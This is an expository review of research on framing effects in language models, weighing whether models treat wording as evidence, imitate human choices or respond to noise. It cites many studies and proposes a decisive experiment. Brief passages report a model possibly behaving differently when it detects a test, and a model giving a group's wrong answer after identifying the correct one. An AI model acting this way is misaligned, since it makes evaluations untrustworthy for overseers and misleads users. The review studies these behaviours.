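A frame is evidence only if someone chose it and the choice depended on something relevant to the decision. Both are usually safe assumptions for a patient listening to a doctor, but not for a language model, because the text in its prompt may come from a worried patient, a researcher's script, a hospital database or the model's own earlier output.

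### Four possible authors

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "15% of patients die within five years", and the model has to judge how good the treatment is. What the model can learn from the choice of "die" over "survive" depends on who wrote the sentence. According to *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), listeners need to judge both a speaker's competence on the topic and the speaker's motivation, which includes intentions and incentives.

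A user who wants advice chooses their words for some reason, but may not know much about the topic. A doctor who says "15% die" may know that other treatments are safer, whereas a patient usually asks because they don't know. The patient's wording may show that they are frightened, which matters for how the model should reply but isn't evidence that the treatment is worse than usual. If the patient is repeating a doctor's phrase, though, the wording can be some evidence of the doctor's opinion.

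A benchmark like Malberg and colleagues' presents every item in both frames, so the frame conveys nothing even if the benchmark's author is an expert. A model usually lacks this information, as do most people in framing experiments. But the disease problem may have appeared many times in the model's training text, so the model has a better chance than they do of recognising an experiment. If it treats frames only as evidence, recognising an experiment should make it less sensitive to the wording.

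A tool with a fixed template, such as a hospital database that always reports a "mortality rate", is like the shop that labels all its beef by the percentage of lean meat, so its choice of words carries no information. If a programmer had instead set the tool to mention deaths only when they exceeded some threshold, "15% die" would be strong evidence that the rate was high, even though no person chose those words for this treatment.

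Models often restate a problem before solving it. If a model changes "85% survive" to "15% die" during its reasoning, the new wording adds no information about the treatment, because the model produced it from information it already had. Information leakage therefore can't justify a change of answer. Notes passed between separate runs of a model are an exception. An AI agent may read a summary that an earlier run wrote after processing files that are no longer available, and the summary's wording may carry information about what was in those files that the later run can use.

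### When the model can't tell who wrote the prompt

A model that doesn't know which of these authors it is dealing with should discount the frame rather than ignore it. Suppose the model initially thinks that a treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. It believes that informed speakers choose frames as the participants in the dice experiment chose colours, using the positive frame for 83% of better treatments and 36% of worse ones. Let *h* be the probability that such a speaker wrote the prompt, and suppose that a coin toss decided the frame otherwise. Then

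P(positive frame | better) = 0.83*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*)

P(positive frame | worse) = 0.36*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*)

Bayes' theorem gives the results below. The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that the treatment deserves a 6 if it is better than usual and a 4 if it is worse.

| Probability of an informed speaker (*h*) | P(better) after the positive frame | P(better) after the negative frame | Justified gap in average ratings |
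|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 61% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 52% | 48% | 0.1 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A phrase is weaker evidence if a fixed template could have produced it. Suppose a report is equally likely to come from an informed speaker or from a database that always reports deaths. "15% die" then lowers the probability that the treatment is better to 42% instead of 37%. "85% survive" still raises it to 70%, because the database never uses those words.

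*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to reports of unknown reliability. It tests whether a model can judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. A simulated reporter draws another chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, but the model isn't told that figure. If the model treats the report as no more reliable than a coin toss, the report has no effect on its calculation. If it assumes any reliability between 50% and 100%, the report still counts, but for less than a fully reliable one would.

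A model can look for clues about the prompt's author. A number in a database field probably came from a template, and a request for a rating on a seven-point scale may well come from a test. If the writer might have other interests, a statement that a doctor supplied the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because, as *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out, a writer can easily make such claims whether or not they are true. When the stakes are high, the model can ask where the figure came from, or look up the usual survival rate instead of inferring it from the wording.

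### How next-word prediction could teach the inference

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that this can lead a model to represent the people who wrote the text. What people write depends on their beliefs and goals, so a model that infers these from the text so far can make better predictions, even though it never has direct evidence of what a writer was thinking.

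The dice experiment shows how this could work for frames. Suppose a model were trained on many reports by its participants, each of which describes three black and three white rolls by mentioning one colour, then names the die. Half of the writers had the mostly white die and half had the mostly black one. A model that ignored the colour mentioned could name the right die only 50% of the time. A model that predicted the mostly white die after "black" and the mostly black die after "white" would be right about 74% of the time. Because training favours better predictions, it favours learning what the choice of colour suggests. If medical writers tend to mention deaths when a death rate is unusually high, a model can similarly learn that "15% die" often precedes a discussion of safer treatments.

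A mathematical result supports part of this argument. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a model that had perfectly learned the statistics of a body of text would contain enough information to determine whether one sentence entails another, assuming the text's writers followed Grice's principles of cooperative communication. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains that such writers try to be informative without using long or complex sentences, so they have little reason to add a sentence that the previous one already entails. This leaves a pattern in how often sentences occur together.

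The proof shows that writers' aims can leave traces in the statistics of text, but it doesn't show that real models learn what frames suggest. No real model is ideal, and real writers often repeat themselves. Equivalent frames also entail each other, so a model would have to learn the difference between them from other patterns in the text.

### The imitation explanation

Training text also records what people chose. If people who read that "400 people will die" usually pick the gamble, a model that predicts text well will learn to pick the gamble after those words. It can do this without inferring anything about the speaker or the options.

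Inference and imitation are hard to separate because both start from the same text and can make a model respond to frames as people do. Adding information to the prompt could help distinguish them. If a model treats the frame as a hint, telling it that the wording was part of an experiment should shrink the effect. If the model is copying human choices, the effect should persist, and it may grow if the prompt mentions how people behave in such experiments.

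In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) compared prompts that named the psychological experiment with prompts that presented the same problem as a routine task. The framing test gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the disease problem and an invented logistics problem with the same structure. The table shows the percentage of sure choices under the gain frame minus the percentage under the loss frame.

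| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented logistics problem | 2 points | 79 points |

Naming the experiment greatly increased the effect, which is the opposite of what the leakage account predicts. Simple recall of the published figures doesn't explain the result either, because it should have made the effect larger for the famous problem. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general script for what happens in framing experiments, or that it behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. The model may also have taken the name as an instruction to act like a typical participant.

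Without the name, the model almost always chose the sure option under both frames, which left little room for a framing effect. Bose also ran versions that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded. In those without the name, it chose the sure option only about half the time, but the usual effect still didn't appear. The gap was 4 points in the disease problem and 14 points in the opposite direction in the logistics problem. The experiment shows that a model can produce a large, human-like framing effect that has little to do with reading the wording as a hint, but it can't show how common this pattern is, because it used only one model and one scenario of each type.

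*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that imitation can't be the full explanation. The researchers gave twelve models, released in 2023 or 2024, six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. The preference questions included a gain-loss framing problem about money. The belief questions tested, for example, whether a model neglects base rates or commits the gambler's fallacy. The researchers classified answers as rational, as irrational in the way most people's answers are, or as neither.

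| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (out of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models gave less human-like answers about preferences and made more mistakes about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Better copying of people wouldn't explain both trends, because larger models should then have copied human errors about probability as well. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that larger models are better at finding the statistical truth where there is one and that training on human feedback makes their preferences more human.

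The models' response to one attempt to remove the biases looks more like imitation. Bini and colleagues told the models to act as rational investors, summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choice, and warned the models not to make those mistakes. Compared with the instruction to be rational alone, this reduced rational answers to three of the preference questions by about 29% and increased human-like answers by about 20%. They attribute this to information overload. But a detailed procedure for calculating expected utility also added a lot of information, and they report only that it failed to reduce the biases. Describing how people choose may make a model more likely to choose that way, even if the prompt warns against it.

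### Which stage of training matters

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning, when developers later train it to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases, including framing, which they measured with Malberg and colleagues' test.

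Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably, but the ordering was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could account for some of the difference.

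Fine-tuning still had large effects on particular biases. Before fine-tuning, the believability of a conclusion had little effect on how OLMo and T5 judged valid arguments. After their original fine-tuning, T5 had a strong bias in the expected direction (0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1) and OLMo had one in the opposite direction (−0.32). Itzhak and colleagues interpret such changes as fine-tuning bringing out tendencies that the models had already acquired in pretraining.

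These results don't favour inference over imitation, because pretraining text contains both the correlations that would teach a model what a frame suggests and the human choices that it could copy. They also don't refute Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human feedback, because Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets and didn't test training on human preferences.

### How models compare with people as listeners and speakers

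The inference explanation requires that models can work out what speakers mean, and recent models can often do this well. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests them with a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale from 0 to 100, where the two ends are opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for example, one person's clue for 70 was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76. The experiment used 100 such problems and 708 human participants.

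The best models guessed about as accurately as people, and their average guesses correlated with the human averages at above 0.9. They did this without writing out any reasoning first. However, people's guesses varied more than the models', so a model can match the typical human interpretation and still understate how uncertain that interpretation is.

The models had more trouble giving clues. Their clues improved when the researchers added a calculation from the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. The theory starts with a literal listener, who assigns a probability to each target given a clue. The speaker then favours clues that make this listener likely to guess the target:

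P(clue | target) = P_literal(target | clue) / the sum of P_literal(target | other clue) over all the available clues, including this one

A more sophisticated listener uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from the clue to the target. A listener extracts information from a frame in the same way, but the standard theory doesn't predict information leakage. "85% survive" and "15% die" are true in the same circumstances, so the literal listener draws the same conclusion from both. The speaker therefore has no reason to use one phrase more often when a treatment is better than usual, and the sophisticated listener learns nothing from the choice. To predict leakage, the theory would need a further assumption, for example, that speakers find it easier to mention whatever exceeds the reference point. A language model could do very well at this kind of game without knowing what frames suggest.

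An earlier study, Jian and Siddharth's *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024), found Llama3-8B-Instruct much weaker as a speaker. The model played 2,940 games in which it had to identify one of seven pieces of furniture for a listener. A good speaker leaves out details the listener doesn't need, so "the chair" is enough if there is only one. The probabilities the model gave to the possible descriptions had a linear correlation of only about 0.30 with those from the Rational Speech Act theory. The rankings were more similar, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.74 for two versions of the theory. The model tended to favour full literal descriptions over shorter, adequate ones. It was a small model from 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

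### Reasoning can remove a hint

More reasoning doesn't always make a model better at understanding what a speaker implies. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Listeners usually conclude this, because a speaker who knew that all the boys played would have said "all". Kou and colleagues had the same models answer with and without reasoning first, or with more and less reasoning.

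Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or", or both more literally. The share of answers that took "some" to imply "not all" fell by 28 points in Qwen3-8B and 51 points in Qwen3-32B. In GPT-5, it was 21 points lower at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 moved in the other direction, and the results for Claude models depended on how the researchers asked the question. Reasoning often improved other inferences. On one test, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at interpreting indirect answers by 17.5 points.

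Kou and colleagues also cut off the reasoning at different points and forced the model to answer. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B drew the usual conclusion from "some" 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after the first 128 tokens (word fragments) and fell to 1% by the end. The reasoning seemed to include the speaker's likely meaning at first, then rule it out because the sentence didn't strictly entail it.

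Inferring "not all" from "some" isn't a framing effect, because "some" and "all" aren't logically equivalent. But like inferences from framing, it depends on what the speaker could have said instead. This complicates the evidence that reasoning reduces framing effects. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. Reasoning may help these models identify two options as the same, which is an improvement if the wording carries no information. But it may also lead them to ignore useful information that the wording suggests but doesn't entail.

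Later training can have a similar effect. Without reasoning, the base version of OLMo-3 drew the usual conclusion from "some" 76% of the time, compared with 40% after developers fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning. In Tülu 3, the figure fell from 46% to 14% after training on preferences between answers. Later training therefore affects how much a model relies on what pretraining may have taught it about what people tend to suggest by their wording.

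Most of the models also did poorly at accounting for what the speaker knew. If a teacher has marked only half of the exams, "some students passed" doesn't suggest that others failed. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every case or only some of them. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B took "some" to mean "not all" only 4 points more often when the speaker had checked every case. The gap was 84 points for gpt-oss-120B at low reasoning effort and 63 points at high effort. A model that doesn't account for what the speaker knows will have trouble distinguishing "15% die" said by a doctor from the same words said by a frightened patient.

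### Detecting an intention and acting on it

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for speakers' intentions inside models. In the main experiment, someone shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The message ended with the same words in both cases, and only an earlier sentence showed what the person wanted. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the intention from the model's internal activity just before it replied.

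The probe was 100% accurate in all six models, even for phrasings it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The probe was also 99% accurate on two models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, which supports Andreas's argument that models learn about writers from next-word prediction. In a harder version, the person never stated what they wanted but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe was still 87% to 95% accurate, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

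The models didn't always act on this information. When the person wanted only recognition, three of the six avoided offering unrequested feedback 57% to 65% of the time, and the other three 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon then altered the internal activity of the first three models along a direction linked to the intention, which raised their rates to between 85% and 98%. This is evidence that the information can affect the reply, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

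The same method gave a different result when people described a problem and wanted either sympathy or a solution. The probe identified which they wanted 71% to 86% of the time. But in the two models for which Kwon reports the comparison, changing the activity along the corresponding direction did not affect the replies clearly more than changing it in random directions. The models therefore contained information about what the speaker wanted, but there was no good evidence that it shaped their replies.

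A model might infer that whoever wrote "15% die" thinks poorly of a treatment, yet rate it low only because "die" usually appears near unfavourable judgments. So a model's ability to infer the writer's opinion doesn't show that the inference caused the framing effect. To show that it did, researchers would have to change what the model infers while keeping the words the same, and check whether the rating changes.

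## Whether framing effects in models behave like inference

A model that treats a frame as evidence about the circumstances should respond less to the frame when it stops being evidence. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by keeping the frame, changing what the prompt reveals about the facts or the speaker, and checking whether the framing effect changes as it would if the model were drawing inferences from the frame.

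### What each explanation predicts

The main alternatives to inference are imitation, in which the model reproduces the choices people make after similar wording, and noise. Noise here includes both the randomness in a model's answers to a single prompt and its sensitivity to details of the text that carry no relevant information, such as a line break.

| Change to the test | Inference | Imitation | Noise |
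|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the usual level | The effect shrinks | It shrinks only as much as it does in people | No consistent change |
| The prompt gives both frames | The effect shrinks | It shrinks only as much as it does in people | No consistent change |
| A coin toss picks the frame | The effect disappears | The effect persists | No consistent change |
| The speaker is an opponent | The effect shrinks | The effect shrinks | No consistent change |
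| The model has to choose the frame | Its choice depends on the reference point or its opinion | The same | No pattern |
| The sentence changes but the frame doesn't | The effect keeps its direction | The effect keeps its direction | The direction varies |

Telling a model that a coin toss chose the wording is the best way to separate inference from imitation, because people do badly on this test. A random choice of wording carries no information, yet Leong and McKenzie's participants responded to "missed 60%" about as strongly when a computer had picked the phrase at random. A model that copies people should make the same mistake. Telling the model that an opponent chose the wording is less useful, since people do discount what rivals tell them. Asking the model to choose a frame doesn't separate the two explanations, because it could copy speakers' habits without understanding what listeners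 can infer from them.

A plain aversion to words like "die" would also produce a framing effect that persists when a coin toss decides the wording. Unlike an effect caused by imitation, this one should largely disappear when the prompt gives both frames, because the model then reads the unpleasant word in either case.

### Letting the model read more

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether extra information reduces the framing effect. They wrote seven cards for each of four scenarios. Each card covered a topic such as cost, timing or the worst case, and had a line about each option. A model either chose without any cards or could first open up to two, three or four. The six models, all fairly old and answering without reasoning, made 11,519 choices in total. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

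| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The frame affected five of the six models less with four cards than with none, as one would expect if they had relied on the wording because they had no other information. But Chandramouli and Gernand give several other possible reasons for the drop. Most of the cards count against the gamble, and under gain wording the models already chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs. Any push towards safety would therefore narrow the gap by raising safe choices under loss wording, even if the models were as sensitive to the frame as before. The format also changed, because models with cards picked which ones to open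 before answering in a second step. And since the models picked their own cards, a higher limit changed what they read as well as how much.

The cards also exposed models to both frames, since the "Benefits" card describes outcomes as kept or saved and the "Worst case" card describes them as lost or not saved. The counts of opened cards allow a rough check on whether this mattered. With a limit of two cards, GPT-4.1 opened "Benefits" in only 12% of runs, and so in at most 24% of the loss-worded ones, yet its gap had already fallen from 62 points to 11. Seeing both frames therefore can't explain most of its improvement. It also didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which had a gap of 66 points with a limit of four, even though it opened "Worst case" in 95% of runs and "Benefits" in 86%, and so saw both in at least 81%.

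The remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came almost entirely from the disease outbreak described in terms of deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and in at least 96% of runs in every other scenario. The models may have memorized the published disease problem, or they may respond strongly to any mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

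GPT-4o-mini's results also depended heavily on the exact sentences. With cards, its gap differed by 35 to 48 points between versions of the scenarios with the same numbers and frames. If the model were responding to a hint in the gain or loss wording, these paraphrases should have preserved the hint.

Even a cleaner version of this experiment would test the leakage account only weakly, because the account doesn't yet explain why "200 people will be saved" should favour the sure option. It makes much clearer predictions about attribute framing.

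### Inference or role-play

In Bose's test, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment. This could be called inference, since a model that reads that it is in a framing experiment may conclude that the experimenter wants a framing effect and produce one. That conclusion is about what the prompt asks for, and it gives the model no evidence about which program is better.

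Another of Bose's experiments makes role-play look likely. It was based on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. The model conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when the prompt presented the task as routine. In the conforming answers, it identified the correct line but then gave the group's answer.

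When the prompt named the framing experiment and described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the usual pattern reversed. The model chose the sure option 32 points less often under gain wording than under loss wording in the disease problem, and 46 points less often in the invented logistics problem. Copying typical human answers wouldn't produce this reversal, but playing a contrary participant might. Bose cautions that the description includes being "comfortable disagreeing with others", so the model may have followed it as an instruction.

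Bose suggests giving the experiment the wrong name. If calling the disease problem an anchoring study removed the framing effect, the model would seem to be acting out whatever the name suggests. If the effect remained, any sign of a psychology experiment might be enough to trigger it.

The same model came closer to inference in a test of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. The number had no effect when the model could already answer the question correctly. When the question was about an invented quantity, the model gave almost exactly the number in the prompt, which, as Bose notes, may be reasonable without other information. Researchers could test framing in the same way, by comparing a treatment whose usual survival rate the model can state with an invented one. If framing effects work like inference, the effect should be larger for the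 invented treatment.

### When the prompt contains the answer

A hint in the wording can't excuse a wrong answer if the prompt contains everything needed to find the right one. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems comparing two people on a quantity such as time spent, money spent or distance travelled. Models had to work out both totals and say whether the second person's was "more", "less" or "equal". Some prompts also contained a cue, either in a question, such as whether Person A had spent more, or in a remark, such as that Person A often spends more.

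The researchers measured errors in each direction separately. For example, they calculated how often a model answered "more" on problems where "more" was wrong. The six models, tested in May 2025, usually made more errors in the direction of the cue word. When models answered in one word, cues containing "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers to as much as 94%, although models rarely made this mistake without a cue.

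However, a model that has to answer in one word may not have worked out the totals, and someone unsure of a sum might sensibly look for a hint in the question. When the models reasoned freely before answering, most error rates fell below 30%. This drop could have occurred because the models no longer needed hints or because they processed the question more carefully.

When the researchers required the reasoning and the answer in a fixed format, some of the remaining errors came after correct arithmetic. A model would correctly work out that Person B spent more, then use the word from the cue and report that Person A spent less, which the researchers scored as wrong.

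The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 offer a way to tell whether a model is following a hint or repeating a word. The answer describes Person B, but Shafiei and colleagues' example remark is about Person A. If the remark says that Person A often spends less, it hints that Person B spends *more*. The table shows how often the model wrongly answered "more".

| Remark | At the start of the prompt | At the end of the prompt |
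|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% |
| Contains "more" | 28% | 25% |
| Contains "less" | 51% | 58% |

The model wrongly answered "more" most often after a remark containing "less". If all the remarks were about Person A, it was following what they suggested rather than repeating their words. Shafiei and colleagues propose that the model's assumptions about demographic groups override the cue, but these prompts mentioned no such group. A model can respond to a hint as inference predicts and still be wrong. These answers were mistakes because the problem stated both totals, which made what Person A often does irrelevant.

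Other benchmarks use questions that lean towards a particular answer. In *FramingQA* (2026), every model was more accurate when the question leaned towards the right answer (70% to 90%) than when it was neutral (55% to 62%), and less accurate when it leaned towards a wrong one (48% to 62%). Leaning questions are not frames in the strict sense, because they add some information about what the asker believes. The direction of the shift is consistent with a model trusting the asker, but also with it repeating whatever answer the question primes.

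### Saying no to both questions

Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. This is hard to explain as inference from the wording. The question "do you oppose this?" presumably suggests, if anything, that there are reasons to oppose the action, which should make "yes" more likely.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the causes of such answers in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, which judged twenty moral dilemmas in more than 1.35 million trials. Huang varied whether the question used "approve" or "oppose" and whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in other trials replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B. This separated a preference for a particular word or position from a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. The scores below run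 from −1 to 1 and come from two models answering without reasoning.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Total bias towards "yes" in a simple test with reversed questions | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word "yes" | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to the position of "yes" | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Preference for affirming the proposal, measured with neutral labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and, less strongly, the answer printed last. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting the proposal. The question's wording could have conveyed the same information under either set of labels, so leaked information doesn't explain this model's bias.

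Luna's bias is more ambiguous. It looked almost unbiased on the simple test, but with neutral labels it tended to approve when the question was about approving and to oppose when the question was about opposing. Huang's experiment can't show whether Luna used the question as a hint about the right answer or has a general habit of agreeing. With more reasoning, this bias fell from 0.42 to 0.22 while the result of the simple test hardly changed, so a researcher using only that test would have missed the improvement.

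Answering "no" to both a question and its reverse isn't always a contradiction, since an action can be neither wise nor unwise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool would be wise, and then whether it would be unwise or a mistake. Five of the models, including three of Google's Gemma models, gave consistent answers, saying "yes" 19% to 36% of the time to the first question and 75% to 90% of the time to the second. Some other models mostly said "no" to both. They could have meant that using the tool was neither wise nor unwise, but a bias towards the word "no" would produce the same answers.

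Huang found that these biases mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. In the model he fitted, the probability of choosing a course of action is

P = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where θ is how strongly the model favours that course, *m* is the pull of the question's form, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. The sign before *m* depends on the form. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses the course 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. A model that strongly favours the course (θ = 1) chooses it more than 98% of the time under both.

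Inference produces the same pattern. By Bayes' theorem, a hint multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, which changes the probability most when it starts near 50%. So a large gap in choices may mean only that the options were closely matched, and a strong effect may barely change the choices of a model that already strongly favored one option. Ratings and probabilities are usually better than choices for comparing the size of an effect across conditions.

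Much of the problem seems to come from the answer format. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified those decisions, the classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings Huang had collected separately.

### Shifts with no consistent direction

If a phrase conveys a hint, small changes elsewhere in the prompt shouldn't reverse its effect. Mohammadi (2024) tested this in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, whose current version reports experiments on newer models. One question offered a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, gave the cheaper flight a probability of 43.8%. Adding "only" before "$200" raised this to 53.1%.

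Adding "only" may have raised the probability by suggesting that $200 is a low price, but inserting four invisible characters after the question instead also raised it to 53.1%.

Mohammadi then added "only" to 1,024 versions of the question, made from different combinations of ten small edits such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. The probability of the cheaper flight rose in 347 versions, fell in 429 and stayed the same in 248. The average effect was close to zero. Someone who tested only the original wording would have reported a framing effect that most of the other wordings didn't show.

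The word "only" made two Gemma models less likely to choose the cheaper flight in nearly every version. The effect is too consistent to be noise, but it is the opposite of what an advertiser would want. The models might have treated "only" as sales talk and counted it against the flight, or they might have learned some other association with the word.

These results show a weakness in the usual check for noise, which is to repeat an identical prompt. Repetition shows how much a model's answers vary, but the answers all come from the same probabilities because the text hasn't changed. To find out whether framing has a larger effect than irrelevant details, researchers have to vary some of those details too. They also need to test decisions that aren't close. When one flight was better in at least one respect and no worse in the other, all four of Mohammadi's models gave it a probability above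 90%.

Paraphrasing the instructions also makes models less consistent when they grade other models' work. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five versions of each set of grading instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same instructions gave a kappa of 0.89. Across different versions, kappa averaged 0.40 in their main results table, although they report 0.24 elsewhere. Human graders who used the paraphrased instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

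Subasic and colleagues offer a Gricean explanation. In one version, the model is asked whether a response is "understandable", and in another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The extra words may imply that the response isn't obviously easy to follow, and so lead the model to apply a higher standard. But the longer version also sets a higher standard when read literally, because a difficult text can still be understandable. When human annotators rated whether the paraphrases required the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement between models may reflect real differences in meaning.

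If the Gricean explanation is right, the longer instruction should make most models stricter. Subasic and colleagues didn't report a test of this. They looked for features of the wording, such as its length or the role it assigned to the grader, that consistently made different models agree more, and found none. This suggests that no simple rule produces good instructions, but it doesn't show that the models respond randomly to particular phrases.

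### Why reasoning models don't settle the matter

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and found that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain-loss framing and reasoning models were not. The people and models chose between pairs of options with different chances of winning or losing money. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. For the leading conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. Comparisons between open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggested that this training was the main cause of the difference.

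For a model whose only goal is to maximise its average payoff, framing effects would be errors that better reasoning corrects, because the stated amounts and probabilities determine the best option. But a patient who reads that 15% die may not know the usual death rate and can't calculate it. If reasoning leads a model to take "15% die" more literally, as it often did with "some" in Kou and colleagues' tests, the model's answer may change without improving.

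There is also some doubt about whether the experiment measured framing in the strict sense. Ge and colleagues calculated consistency between frames by averaging the following quantity over their problems:

1 − |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

Here P is how often the model chooses a particular option under each frame. A model that always chooses the option under the gain frame and never under the loss frame scores a perfect 1, and one that always chooses it under both scores 0. If the two versions described the same outcomes, this would wrongly reward a model for changing its choice. The scoring makes sense if the loss version replaces each possible win with an equal loss, which turns the better option into the worse one. But then the two versions would not be logically equivalent, because winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes.

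Someone who behaves as prospect theory predicts, taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss, would also score 1 on this measure. So the result may show that reasoning models calculate payoffs reliably for both wins and losses, without showing how they respond to two descriptions of the same outcome.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test would keep the frame the same and vary how it was chosen. The experimenter could invent 200 treatments for fictional diseases, so that the model's training data couldn't supply the usual survival rates.

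The model would first act as a speaker. The prompt would give a treatment's survival rate as 85%, specify whether this is better or worse than usual, and instruct the model to describe the treatment as either "85% survive" or "15% die". Suppose the model chooses "85% survive" for 80% of the better treatments and 50% of the worse ones.

In separate conversations, the model would then act as a patient's adviser. It would read one of the two phrases, without the usual rate, and rate the treatment from 1 to 7. If it expects doctors to choose their words as it does, and initially thinks that the treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than usual, it should conclude that

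P(better | "survive") = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50) ≈ 62%

P(better | "die") = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50) ≈ 29%

If the model would give a 6 to a better-than-usual treatment and a 4 to a worse one, its average ratings should differ by about 0.7 points. The prompt would also explain where the phrase came from. The table gives the gap expected under each explanation, assuming imitation happens to produce an effect of the same size.

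| What the prompt says | Inference | Imitation or dislike of "die" | Noise, averaged over many wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor chose the phrase | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A doctor chose it in half of all reports, and a coin toss in the rest | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A coin toss chose it | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The middle condition tests whether a model has merely learned to ignore the wording whenever a prompt mentions chance. Such a model would show no effect in either condition with a coin. A model that weighs the evidence should show about half the original effect when half the reports come from doctors.

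Mentioning a coin could also change the answers for some unrelated reason. To check, the experimenter could add a version in which the doctor chooses the phrase and tosses a coin only to decide whether to send the report by post or email. The gap should then stay at 0.7. The experimenter could also make harmless edits, such as adding a blank line or changing "patients" to "people", to measure how much the ratings move when nothing relevant has changed.

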